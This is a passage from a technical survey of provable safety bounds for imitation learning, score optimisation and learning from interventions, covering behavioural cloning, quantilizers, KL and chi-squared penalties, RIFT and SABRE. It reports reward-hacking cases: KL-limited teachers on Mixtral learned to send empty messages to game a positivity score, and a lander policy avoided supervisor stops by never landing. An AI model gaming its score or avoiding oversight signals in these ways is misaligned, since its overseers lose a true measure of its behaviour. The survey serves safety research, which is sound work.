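For a one-off catastrophe, DAgger's advantage is less certain. The cost of a drive is then at most 1, and u is the largest increase in the chance of catastrophe that a single wrong action can cause. On a wide, empty road, u may be close to zero, because an expert can correct almost any swerve. Beside a cliff, u may be 1, and the bound is then Tε again. Since u covers every action in every state the learner reaches, a single stretch of cliff road can raise it to 1 for the whole drive.

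DAgger's full guarantee also contains an additive constant, which is still about one after roughly uT rounds of training. About one extra failure per drive is tolerable when the alternative is ten, but adding one to a probability makes the bound vacuous, because no probability exceeds one. Further training shrinks the constant. Ignoring logarithms and constant factors, getting it down to 0.01 with u = 1 and T = 1,000 would take around 100,000 rounds. During those rounds the car has to get itself into dangerous situations so that the expert can label what it should have done. This is a poor way to train it where one mistake can be catastrophic, such as near a cliff.

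### Does a longer drive need more data?

For years, researchers took the T² bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of behavioural cloning's apparent disadvantage came from the training objective and how earlier proofs counted errors.

They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which many systems already use. For each recorded step, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the person's action. The sum over a drive is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so minimizing the loss picks the policy that makes the complete recorded drives most likely.

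This allows a proof about whole drives. Earlier proofs bounded the error per step and then multiplied by T. Foster and colleagues directly bound the chance that a drive contains any disagreement, and that chance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded drives. It is also the same whether the person or the learned policy is driving, since either way it depends on the stretch of road before they first disagree. If the total cost of a drive is between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

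extra cost ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

where N is the number of policies the learner chooses from. T doesn't appear. For a catastrophe, R is 1, so longer drives need no more recordings. For failures that add up at every step, R is T, and the extra cost grows with T instead of T².

The guarantee still requires many drives. With δ = 0.05, a learner choosing among a million policies needs about 14,000 drives to guarantee at most 1% extra risk, or about 390 hours at 100 seconds per drive. If we count possible policies the same way for a small neural network with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each, the learner needs about 177 million drives. More refined measures of the size of a policy class can reduce the number of drives needed. The recordings that Li and colleagues used for cloning would fill 36 full-length drives. With that many, the bound on extra risk is 0.97 even if the learner chooses between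 only two policies.

The theorem also rests on assumptions that suit a recorded program better than a person:

- One of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. HACO's driver watched the road, while the car received its own speed and heading, navigation information and 240 distance readings. If the driver reacted to anything that these inputs leave out, no policy could match. With a small mismatch at each step, Foster and colleagues show that the factor of T can come back.
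- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary, the error generally shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n. Cutting the error to 1% then takes a number of drives proportional to 10,000 instead of 100.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. With separate parameters for each step, there is T times as much to learn, and interactive training can have an advantage.

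Under these assumptions, no interactive method can beat cloning on every problem. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which a single mistake adds at most 1 to the total loss, yet every method, interactive or not, has an extra loss of at least a constant times T/n. They also give cases where interaction helps a lot. In one, the expert's opening action is very hard to imitate but easy to correct a step later, so DAgger can learn the correction, while cloning has to learn the opening action.

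The paper's experiments agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that the expert's average total stayed the same, longer episodes didn't significantly increase the clone's shortfall. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall did grow, apparently because longer sequences need a more complex policy. Every expert was a neural network with the same architecture as the learner, which isn't possible when the expert is a human driver.

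### Small steering errors can grow

The bounds so far count exact matches between actions, so a person who steers 3.00 degrees and a car that steers 3.01 degrees count as disagreeing. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that such mismatches are unavoidable even in a simple problem where n noiseless examples reduce the average error to about 1/n. The chance of an exact mismatch stays at 1. For steering, ε′ is therefore effectively 1, and the catastrophe bound adds 1,000 to the person's risk on a 1,000-step drive.

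One repair is to count actions as equal if they are close enough. The two drives then drift apart slightly at each step, so the proof must include a limit on the total drift. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the drift can grow exponentially, even when the system settles down by itself after a disturbance.

They explain the problem with a simplified example. Let x be the car's distance from its intended path, and suppose the next distance is either 1.05x + a or −1.05x + a, where a is the steering correction. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which rule applies, because the expert never leaves the path. A smooth policy acts roughly like a = kx near the path, so each step multiplies the distance by 1.05 + k under the first rule or −1.05 + k under the second. Choosing k = −1.05 returns the car to the path under the first rule but more than doubles its distance at each step under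 the second. The best compromise is k = 0, which still lets the distance grow by 5% per step.

In this simplified version, the error grows even if nobody acts. The full construction instead uses two systems that both recover from disturbances when left alone, and the expert's demonstrations look identical in both. Copying the expert in the situations shown cancels the effect that made the systems recover elsewhere. The learner can't correct for this without knowing which system it has.

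Under the resulting theorem, the unaided policy's worst-case extra cost is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the expert's own states, up to a cap. Ignoring constants, an error of one millionth would take 283 steps, or 28 seconds of driving, to grow to about 1. If the system can be unstable without the expert's control, the growth factor can be 2 per step, and the same growth takes only 20 steps. This stronger result applies to every method that learns from recordings alone, although its construction needs more dimensions as the drive gets longer.

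The 1.05 result has narrower assumptions. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and can't practise on it. Its policy must be smooth, have no memory, and add the same kind of randomness in every state. Relaxing these limits on the policy can help. In tests on the difficult system, ordinary cloning got worse during training even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Random actions did better than every learned policy. Policies that committed to several actions at a time avoided exponential growth, and diffusion policies, which can produce more complicated distributions of actions, also beat ordinary cloning.

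Better recordings can help too. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread out smoothly in every direction and the expert's control is stabilizing. Adding some random noise to a demonstrator's controls can produce such data, because the recordings include recoveries from small errors. Recordings of takeovers also include recoveries, but these cluster around the car's mistakes, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover them.

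Exponential growth is a worst case and doesn't appear in every continuous task. Foster and colleagues cloned a policy for a walking robot, which also had continuous actions, and the cloned policy's results didn't get worse over longer episodes. A guarantee for a particular car would need evidence about how that car responds to small steering errors.

### HACO's cars without a supervisor

Li and colleagues tested their cars without a human in control on 50 road scenes kept out of training. The table includes a rough correction for distance, because a car that stops early has less time to hit anything. The correction uses the simulator's test reward, which mainly reflects progress, speed and arrival.

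| Driver | Violations per episode | Success rate | Violations per 100 points of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.16 | 98% | 0.04 |
| HACO | 0.79 | 83% | 0.23 |
| Soft actor-critic with a collision penalty | 0.73 | 82% | 0.19 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.00 | 1% | 0.98 |
| HG-DAgger | 2.38 | 4% | 2.13 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 3.39 | 64% | 1.13 |
| HACO, less frequent takeovers | 0.87 | 40% | 0.39 |
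| HACO, fixed takeover penalty | 0.42 | 0% | 1.81 |

HACO's car had about five times as many violations per episode as the person. The clone's violation rate was only slightly higher than HACO's before the correction and four times as high after it. The policy that stayed parked in the fixed-penalty experiment had the fewest violations of any learned policy but completed no drives.

The human figures come from the recorded demonstrations, which used the training scenes, while the cars drove on new ones, so the two aren't strictly comparable. HACO's 0.79 is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31, and the last four rows come from single runs. The success rate counts arrivals, so a drive with a collision on the way can still count as a success.

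None of the bounds above could have certified HACO's result in advance. The person drove 28% of the steps in training, so if all drives were equally long, at least 28% of them included a takeover. Averaged over training, the takeover inequality therefore can't give an upper bound on the failure probability below 28%. The takeover rate fell during training, so the bound would be lower for the final policy, but it would be useful only if that policy triggered takeovers very rarely.

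The imitation bounds are even further from the measured results. HACO's car had 0.63 more violations per episode than the person. For T²ε′ to guarantee a gap that small over 1,000 steps, the disagreement rate would have to be below 0.00000063, or one disagreement in about 44 hours of driving. With continuous steering, the car would disagree with the person at practically every step.

The test results may not carry over to other settings. Li and colleagues also trained HACO for 8,000 steps in one town in CARLA, another driving simulator, using overhead images of the road as input. In a second town, HACO reached its destination on 35% of drives and averaged 11.84 violations. An agent trained on a written reward for 500,000 steps had the same success rate but averaged 80.84 violations.

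## How far can a policy be optimised beyond imitation before the bound fails?

A policy that copies a person perfectly is as risky as the person and no better at the job. To get a better policy, designers often start from a baseline that behaves like people, score each behaviour, and train the policy to score higher while staying close to the baseline. The score will be wrong about some harmful behaviours, but a simple inequality limits how much more likely training can make them, and using it doesn't require a definition of harm.

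### A cap on every ratio

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the baseline produces behaviour y, which could be a whole drive or a complete written answer, and let π(y) be its probability under the optimised policy. Suppose no behaviour becomes more than k times as likely, so π(y) ≤ k · π₀(y) for every y. Adding up over any set H of behaviours gives

π(H) = Σ π(y) ≤ Σ k · π₀(y) = k · π₀(H)

The probability of any set H of behaviours is therefore at most k times its probability under the baseline, even if H is the set of harmful behaviours that nobody has written down. If each behaviour is assigned a harm of zero or more, expected harm is also at most k times the baseline's. The bound covers the unaided policy, and it's useful only if the baseline rarely does harm.

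Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) applies this inequality. It ranks the baseline's behaviours by score and samples from the best fraction q, keeping their relative odds. Behaviours in that fraction become 1/q times as likely and the rest get probability zero, so k = 1/q. If the baseline causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 100,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one with probability at most 1 in 1,000. The probability reaches that limit only if the score ranks every catastrophe in the top 1%.

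According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this limit on harm. A quantilizer gives the highest-scoring behaviours the maximum allowed probability, 1/q times their baseline, until the probabilities add up to 1. This produces the highest expected score possible under that cap.

Best-of-n sampling, which is easier to run, draws n behaviours from the baseline and uses the one with the highest score. The result can be harmful only if at least one of the n samples is, so the chance of harm is at most n times the baseline's. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of an output y as Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a baseline sample scores no higher than y and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower.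 When no two outputs have the same score, F − G is the baseline probability π₀(y), and Fⁿ − Gⁿ is at most n · π₀(y). For continuous outputs, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the ratio of the best-of-n density to the baseline density as n · Fⁿ⁻¹, which is also at most n.

The gains shrink as n grows, but the upper bound on risk keeps rising. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n outscores a single baseline sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Increasing n from 9 to 99 raises that maximum from 90% to 99%, but raises the risk factor from 9 to 99.

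The inequality limits harms but doesn't limit the loss of benefits that the score leaves out. Suppose half of what people do has unscored benefits worth 100 and the other half has unscored harms of the same size. The baseline averages zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a guarantee on overall performance needs an upper limit on the unscored benefits. If unscored benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

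Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forwards and fell over. The quantilizers beat the ordinary learner in all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping task at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the theorem's conditions.

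Carey's quantilizers were clones of the highest-scoring recordings and could do things that no demonstrator had done, so the factor of 1/q doesn't strictly apply to them. It also doesn't apply to a policy that picks one exact steering angle in each situation, as PVP's cars do. A person whose steering varies continuously has zero probability of picking exactly that angle, so the ratio of the policy's probability to the person's is infinite.

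### What a KL budget allows

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning commonly limit the KL divergence of the policy from the baseline instead. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, so a few very large ratios can hide in it. Let x be the probability of an event under the policy and b its probability under the baseline. Sorting all behaviours into "event" and "no event" can only lower the divergence, so

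KL ≥ x · ln(x/b) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − b))

Suppose b = 0.00001 and the budget is 5 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. At x = 0.494, the first term is 5.34 and the second is −0.34, so their sum just uses up the budget. A policy can reach this value of x by causing the event 49.4% of the time and otherwise behaving like the baseline. The event is then 49,400 times as likely as under the baseline, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 10.8, and it has only about half the weight in the average that defines the KL divergence.

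Rearranging the formula gives a rule of thumb:

x ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/b)

Making the event rarer under the baseline therefore helps very little. With a budget of 5 nats, b would have to be about 10^(−220) to guarantee that x stays below 1%. If b is 1 in 100,000, the budget would have to be as small as 0.0036 nats to guarantee the quantilizer's bound of 1 in 1,000.

These figures are the worst case when only the KL divergence is known, so a policy with a divergence of 5 nats isn't necessarily dangerous. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For n = 403 the formula gives 5 nats, but the chance of the event can't exceed 0.4%.

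The next table illustrates the same point for best-of-100, using three measures of its closeness to the baseline. The average ratio, taken over what the policy does, is at most n²/(2n − 1), which follows from a formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). The last column shows how likely an event with a baseline probability of 1 in 100,000 could be, given only that measure.

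| Measure for best-of-100 | Value at most | Highest chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 100 | 0.1% |
| Average ratio | 50 | 2% |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 37% |

### Staying close to a model of a person

In practice, the baseline is a model trained on records of what people did, and it imitates them with some error. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to such a model without staying close to the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000 because the data can't rule it out. The KL divergence of the people from the model is then only 0.00001 nats. A policy within 5 nats of the model can take the action up to 49.4% of the time. The KL divergence of that policy from the people is infinite, because they never take the action.

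Cohen and colleagues also argue that even an ideal learner leaves such openings. Their theorem concerns a learner that considers every computable explanation of its data and halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program length. Any program that predicts the human's actions can be modified to start maximizing the score once some event E has happened. Until E happens, the original and modified programs make identical predictions, so the data cannot distinguish them.

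If the added instruction takes Δ bits, the learner gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability to programs that make the switch. A policy that always makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence from the learner of at most Δ · ln 2 nats. The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which makes the bound looser but still true. For example, if Δ is 20, the lower bound on the learner's probability is about one in a million and the upper bound on the KL divergence is about 14 nats.

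More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A cap on ratios copes better with the same opening. With k = 100, a one-in-a-million switch can rise only to 1 in 10,000. More generally, if the model's probability for any event is within e of the human's, then

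π(H) ≤ k · (human risk + e)

Optimisation thus multiplies the imitation error as well as the human's own risk. If k = 100, e must be at most 1 in 100,000 to keep the added risk to 1 in 1,000. Under the cloning bound of Foster, Block and Misra, with a million candidate policies, that takes about 14 million recorded drives.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral served as the baseline and also played a student in a written conversation. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The network's design capped the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

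The teachers learned to send empty messages, which tend to get empty replies that count as neutral and earn half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. The teachers used most of their budget on the first few empty messages, after which the model itself predicted more of them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained baseline to the 10-nat teacher in 85% of pairs and to the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

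Since e^10 is about 22,000, Cohen and colleagues reason that the 10-nat teacher would be within 10 nats of real conversations only if roughly one in 22,000 of them featured a teacher who kept silent like this. They find that frequency implausible but didn't measure it. The experiment also doesn't test the whole theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. They discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because that teacher had learned too little.

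Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious model of the human, which gives each action no more probability than any plausible model does and asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible models is correct, a policy within 5 nats of the cautious model is also within 5 nats of the human, so it never does anything the human never does. An action that the human takes once in 100,000 times can still have a probability of 49.4% under the policy, so the remedy works best with a ratio cap. They say nobody has yet found a practical way to build the cautious model for large systems.

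They also rule out total variation distance as a substitute for KL. Limiting it would let an event's probability rise by the same fixed amount however rare the event was. They prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected score, even if the baseline is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

### When is a KL penalty enough?

The 49.4% is a worst case, in which the policy uses its whole budget on one harmful event. Whether training finds that policy depends on how wrong the score can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty works well if large errors are rare enough ("light-tailed"). With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score with no more real benefit than the baseline.

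For example, suppose the score overrates some behaviour by a million points, and the baseline produces that behaviour once in a trillion times. Raising its probability to 1 in 1,000 adds 1,000 points to the average score but only 0.02 nats of KL divergence from the baseline. The score models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, which supports using KL penalties with those models. They expect that future sources of reward may not have light-tailed errors.

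Best-of-n has trouble with score errors too. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider a score whose root-mean-square error is ε on the baseline's answers. Best-of-n makes an answer up to n times as likely, so the average squared error can grow by a factor of n and the typical error can reach ε√n. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, their bound is, ignoring constants and a logarithm,

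shortfall in true reward ≤ C/n + ε√n

The shortfall is measured against some better policy, and C is that policy's average ratio to the baseline. A larger n makes it more likely that the samples include a good answer, but also gives more chances for a bad answer to score highest. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 10,000, at which point the bound is vacuous. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the shortfall grows this way.

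They propose replacing best-of-n with a method that penalises the chi-squared divergence, which they define as half the amount by which the average ratio exceeds 1. With a penalty weight λ, each answer's ratio to the baseline is max(0, (score − c)/λ), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. For scores between 0 and 1, the ratio can't exceed 1 + 1/λ. Under a KL penalty, the ratio is instead proportional to exp(score/λ).

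Suppose the penalty weight λ is 0.1, ordinary answers score 0, and a harmful answer with a baseline probability of 1 in 100,000 scores 1. The chi-squared penalty lets the harmful answer's probability rise to 11 in 100,000, while the KL penalty lets it rise to 18%. A KL penalty would need a weight of about 0.42 to match the chi-squared result. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and training reaches the exact optimum, a KL penalty caps the ratio of trained to baseline probability at exp(1/λ), but this cap grows very quickly as λ decreases.

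On grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the chi-squared method didn't get worse with more samples. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) had already used a chi-squared penalty during training. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes KL as not robust enough and extends the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback to a broad family of divergences that includes it. These results concern true reward, so they apply to a rare catastrophe only when they also cap the ratio.

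### Choosing the cap and the baseline

A quantilizer's designer has to choose q without knowing how often high scores will go to harmful actions. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data to set the cap on π/π₀. The method records what a safe baseline did and whether it caused harm, then estimates the new policy's harm by weighting each record by π/π₀. The cap starts so low that the policy is almost the baseline, and the method raises it for as long as the estimate, plus a safety margin, stays within the user's chosen limit. When the policy runs, it discards some proposed actions at random to stay under the cap.

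Expected harm provably stays controlled with a finite amount of data if the environment doesn't change and the chosen cap doesn't depend too heavily on any one record. Deploying the boldest policy that looks safe wouldn't give this guarantee, because that choice favours policies whose harm the data understates by chance. In an experiment on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit on risk improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on infeasible designs.

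Unlike a quantilizer, this method needs records of harm, and rare catastrophes may not appear in them. Showing with 95% confidence that a baseline's risk is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a catastrophe. The baseline's risk also limits every bound of this kind. Once that risk reaches q, the quantilizer's bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The human drivers in Li and colleagues' study averaged 0.16 violations per episode, so a cap of k = 10 would guarantee only that the policy averages at most 1.6, about twice what the unaided HACO car averaged in tests.

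If no single baseline is known to be safe, using several may help. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume that at least s of a group of models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to that answer, divided by the average of the probabilities from all the models. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

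In each round, the chance of returning a particular answer is exactly the average of those s lowest probabilities. This average is at most the average over the s safest models, so the total risk is at most R times the average risk of those models. With five models, three of which have a risk of 1 in 100,000, and R = 10, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 even if the other two are malicious. However, the algorithm is more likely to give no answer when the models disagree. If the chance of accepting an answer is 50% per round, it gives no answer after 10 rounds 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 1% per round, this rises to 90%. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in the answers they give.

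### Long episodes

A cap on each action is much weaker than the same cap on a whole episode, because the factors multiply across actions. If every action can become 1% more likely than under the baseline, a sequence of 1,000 actions can become about 21,000 times as likely. To keep the factor for a 1,000-action episode to 100, the cap on each action would have to be about 1.0046. KL divergences add rather than multiply, but an average of 0.005 nats per step still adds up to 5 nats over 1,000 steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend watching the total divergence. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the total KL budget, the teachers were silent at least as often as in the shorter conversations.

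Applying the cap to complete behaviours avoids the multiplication. This is easy for written answers, because a system can write 100 and show only one, but a car can't make 100 real drives and keep the best. Even for written answers, the factor applies to each one separately, so the risk builds up over many answers. If the harm comes from a combination of answers, such as a malicious program spread over three, the combined factor can be 100³, or a million.

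Another option is to compare how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. If the optimised policy's discounted visits to each pair are at most k times the baseline's, its discounted failure count is also at most k times the baseline's, by the same addition as before. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a chi-squared penalty on these visitation distributions and proves that it can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. In tests, this penalty often gave better true reward than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to the choice of weight. The tests used a trained network to estimate the divergence, which adds an error that the proof doesn't include.

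The proof also requires the score to correlate with the true reward on the states the baseline visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty weight as σ · √(1 − r²), where r is that correlation and σ is the standard deviation of the score. The weight is 0.44σ when r is 0.9 and 0.87σ when r is 0.5. Setting the weight requires estimating r, which is difficult when nobody can write down the true reward.

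## What can be guaranteed from stop signals and safe-or-unsafe labels?

Unlike scores and demonstrations, which give a policy something to aim for, stops and safe-or-unsafe labels only rule out behavior, but they take little effort to give. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), for example, only requires someone to end a robot's run when it becomes unsafe, which is simpler than steering it back. However, many policies, some of them useless, avoid the same stops.

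### Policies that avoid every stop

Pronovost and colleagues treat each policy as a point, given by its visitation distribution d. If policies may randomize their actions freely, these points fill a convex polytope, which is a solid with flat faces. Let φ(s, a) be the chance that the supervisor stops the policy when it takes action a in state s. The policy's stop rate is then

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

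This is linear in d, so the points with the lowest stop rate make up a single face of the polytope. That face can be a corner, an edge or something much larger.

If a lander can only land, crash or hover, the polytope is a triangle with one behaviour at each corner and mixtures of them in between. Suppose the supervisor stops only crashes. Landing and hovering then both have a stop rate of zero, and the face with the lowest stop rate is the edge between them. If landing earns an average reward of 1 per step and hovering earns 0, two policies on that edge can differ in average reward by as much as 1, even though neither triggers a stop.

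Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the stops are by this spread, the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. A smaller spread means the stops are more informative. If the supervisor also stopped the lander for hovering, the face would shrink to the "land" corner and the spread would be zero.

At one extreme, a supervisor stops every action except the best one. The face is then a single point, the best policy, but the supervisor has to know the best action in every state. At the other extreme, a supervisor stops only one bad action in one state. The face then contains every policy that never takes that action there, including policies that never go near that state and do nothing useful.

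If the spread is at most w, every policy on the face earns within w per step of the best policy on it. Over a discounted episode with γ = 0.99 and a spread of 0.01, a policy on the face therefore loses at most 1 out of a possible 100. With a larger spread, no rule for choosing a policy from the face can be right for every task. Whichever policy the rule picks, another policy on the face takes some action in some state more often or less often, and that other policy is better if the task rewards or penalizes the action accordingly.

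### What RIFT guarantees

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains policies on interventions alone. The learner receives −1 for the step before an intervention and 0 for every other step. In the geometric picture, the method moves toward the lowest face, where interventions are fewest, and then selects the policy with the most varied actions, a criterion unrelated to the task. This is why the simulated lander avoided interventions by never landing.

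Pronovost and colleagues instead choose the policy closest to a starting policy, such as a clone of some demonstrations, that already knows something about the task. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), minimizes

stop rate + ω · (KL divergence from the starting policy)

where ω is a small weight and the divergence is an average over the states that the new policy visits. The starting policy has zero divergence from itself, so its total is just its own stop rate, I₀. The policy with the lowest total can't do worse than that, which gives

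new stop rate + ω · (KL divergence) ≤ I₀

The stop rate therefore cannot rise, and it falls by at least ω times the distance the policy has moved. RLIF's preference for varied actions does not guarantee this, and Pronovost and colleagues show that giving that preference too much weight can raise the stop rate.

The result covers the unaided policy, because I(d) averages over the states the policy would visit if nobody cut its runs short. That also makes I₀ awkward to measure. A real stop ends the run, so to estimate I₀ the supervisor would have to press a button that records a stop without ending it.

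The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. In one check, the researchers set the penalty for stops to zero, which makes the starting policy the optimum. A simulated half-cheetah's performance still collapsed during training, until they replaced the formula for the starting policy's action probabilities with a simpler one. Recording each stop as the true end of an episode caused another collapse, because the policy learned to avoid stops above all else, even when they carried no penalty.

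### From fewer stops to less harm

A lower stop rate means less harm only if stops track harm. Suppose the supervisor stops every harmful action with probability at least p. Then C(s, a) ≤ φ(s, a)/p for every state and action, and averaging over the policy's visits gives

discounted failure count ≤ I₀ / (p · (1 − γ))

With I₀ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.11 if the supervisor catches 90% of harmful actions and 1 if the supervisor catches 10%. If the supervisor never reacts to some kind of harm, p is zero and there is no bound.

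One of the lander experiments had this problem. The simulated supervisor used only the craft's horizontal measurements, which didn't capture how the failed RIFT policies crashed into the ground.

A lower stop rate doesn't ensure less harm, even if the supervisor catches every harmful action. A starting policy might trigger a stop on 2% of steps, all of them false alarms, while the new policy triggers one on 1% of steps, all for harmful actions. The stop rate has halved, but the harm rate has risen from zero to 1%. A guarantee of no more harm than before would require φ to be proportional to harm.

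### RIFT against RLIF

Pronovost and colleagues used simulated supervisors instead of people. Their standard supervisor is a well-trained policy that ends the run when the learner's action would lower the expected future reward by more than a threshold. The stops are informative when this threshold is low, but a high threshold lets through a lot of mediocre behaviour.

In lunar lander tests without a supervisor, RLIF succeeded in 62% of episodes and RIFT in 99%. When the stops came 32 steps late, RLIF fell to 1% and RIFT stayed at 99%. RIFT's lead was largest when the stops were uninformative and the starting policy was good, as the theory predicts. RIFT also worked when the researchers set the limit on descent speed so low that their own expert would have exceeded it. Its policy learned to approach more slowly than any example in its training data, and sometimes circled back for a second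 attempt.

The starting policy has to contribute something that the stops don't. In one test, a starting policy trained only to avoid stops landed nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. A success rate of 99% therefore depends on the particular pairing of supervisor and starting policy, and the theorem guarantees only the lower stop rate.

### RLIF's own guarantee

Luo and colleagues start from the observation that people often notice mistakes they couldn't correct well themselves. For example, a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision gives a useful warning without demonstrating good driving. Their theorem assumes a person who judges actions with a value function, which estimates how much future reward each action leads to. When the agent's action is worse than the person's own by more than a tolerance Δ, the person intervenes with a fixed probability above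 one half, such as 95%. Otherwise, the person intervenes with the remaining probability, which is 5% in this example.

Take first the case where the person's value function describes their own driving. A policy that attracts as few interventions as possible never picks an action that is worse than the person's by more than Δ. If its action differs from the person's on a share m of its steps, the performance difference lemma adds up the losses to

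person's total reward − policy's total reward ≤ Δm / (1 − γ)

With Δ = 0.1, m = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the policy can fall short of the person by at most 2 out of a possible 100.

The full theorem also covers a person who judges by a better "reference" policy that they can't carry out. Its bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the better of the person's policy and the reference policy is Δm/(1 − γ), where m is now the larger of the learned policy's two disagreement rates. This bound doesn't follow from the intervention rule as printed. Suppose one action earns 1 per step, another earns nothing, and the person always picks the worthless one despite knowing better. An agent that copies the person is never worse than the person, so it triggers no more interventions than the best agent would. The copying agent loses the full 100, but with Δ = 0.1 the theorem's bound is only 10. The comparison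 with the reference policy does hold if the person compares the agent's action with the reference policy's action instead of their own.

In experiments, RLIF did far outperform weak experts. On a simulated hopping robot, where a score of 100 matches a strong reference policy, an expert scoring about 15 supervised the learner. RLIF reached 108, while HG-DAgger, which copies the expert's corrections, reached 25. RLIF's score fell to 75 when interventions came at random times, so their timing carried much of the information. With a real robot arm and a human operator, RLIF took 20 minutes to learn to fit a peg into a hole and succeeded in every test.

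None of this bounds harm directly. A shortfall of 2 could mean an extra 2% chance of a crash that lowers the reward by 100, or two extra scrapes that lower it by 1 each. Translating a shortfall into harm requires the true reward, which is unknown.

### Labels that keep every training step safe

Safe-or-unsafe labels can support a much stronger guarantee. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives an algorithm called SABRE that never takes an unsafe action, even while learning. Nobody has to watch the agent live, because a person answers the algorithm's queries between episodes about whether particular actions would have been safe in states the agent has already visited.

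Suppose that it's safe to keep going if the gap to the car ahead is larger than some unknown distance. A person has labelled "keep going" as safe at 10 metres and unsafe at 4 metres. Every threshold in between is still possible, so the action's status is unknown for gaps between 4 and 10 metres. SABRE treats unknown as forbidden, then goes looking for the unknown:

1. It lists every safety rule that agrees with all the labels so far, and allows only policies that are safe under every rule on the list.
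2. Among those policies, it trains one to reach states where the rules disagree about some action. The car might close the gap to 7 metres and then brake, which it already knows is safe.
3. It runs that policy for a batch of episodes and asks the person about the actions on which the rules disagreed. If keeping going at 7 metres is safe, only gaps between 4 and 7 metres remain unknown.
4. After enough rounds, it trains a policy for the real task, again using only actions that every remaining rule calls safe.

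Correct labels never eliminate the true rule, so it always stays on the list of remaining rules. Any action that every rule on the list calls safe is therefore safe under the true rule. This guarantee holds with certainty and without a supervisor, both for the policies that act during training and for the final policy. The Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained on similar labels had no such guarantee, because it relied on a single learned rule.

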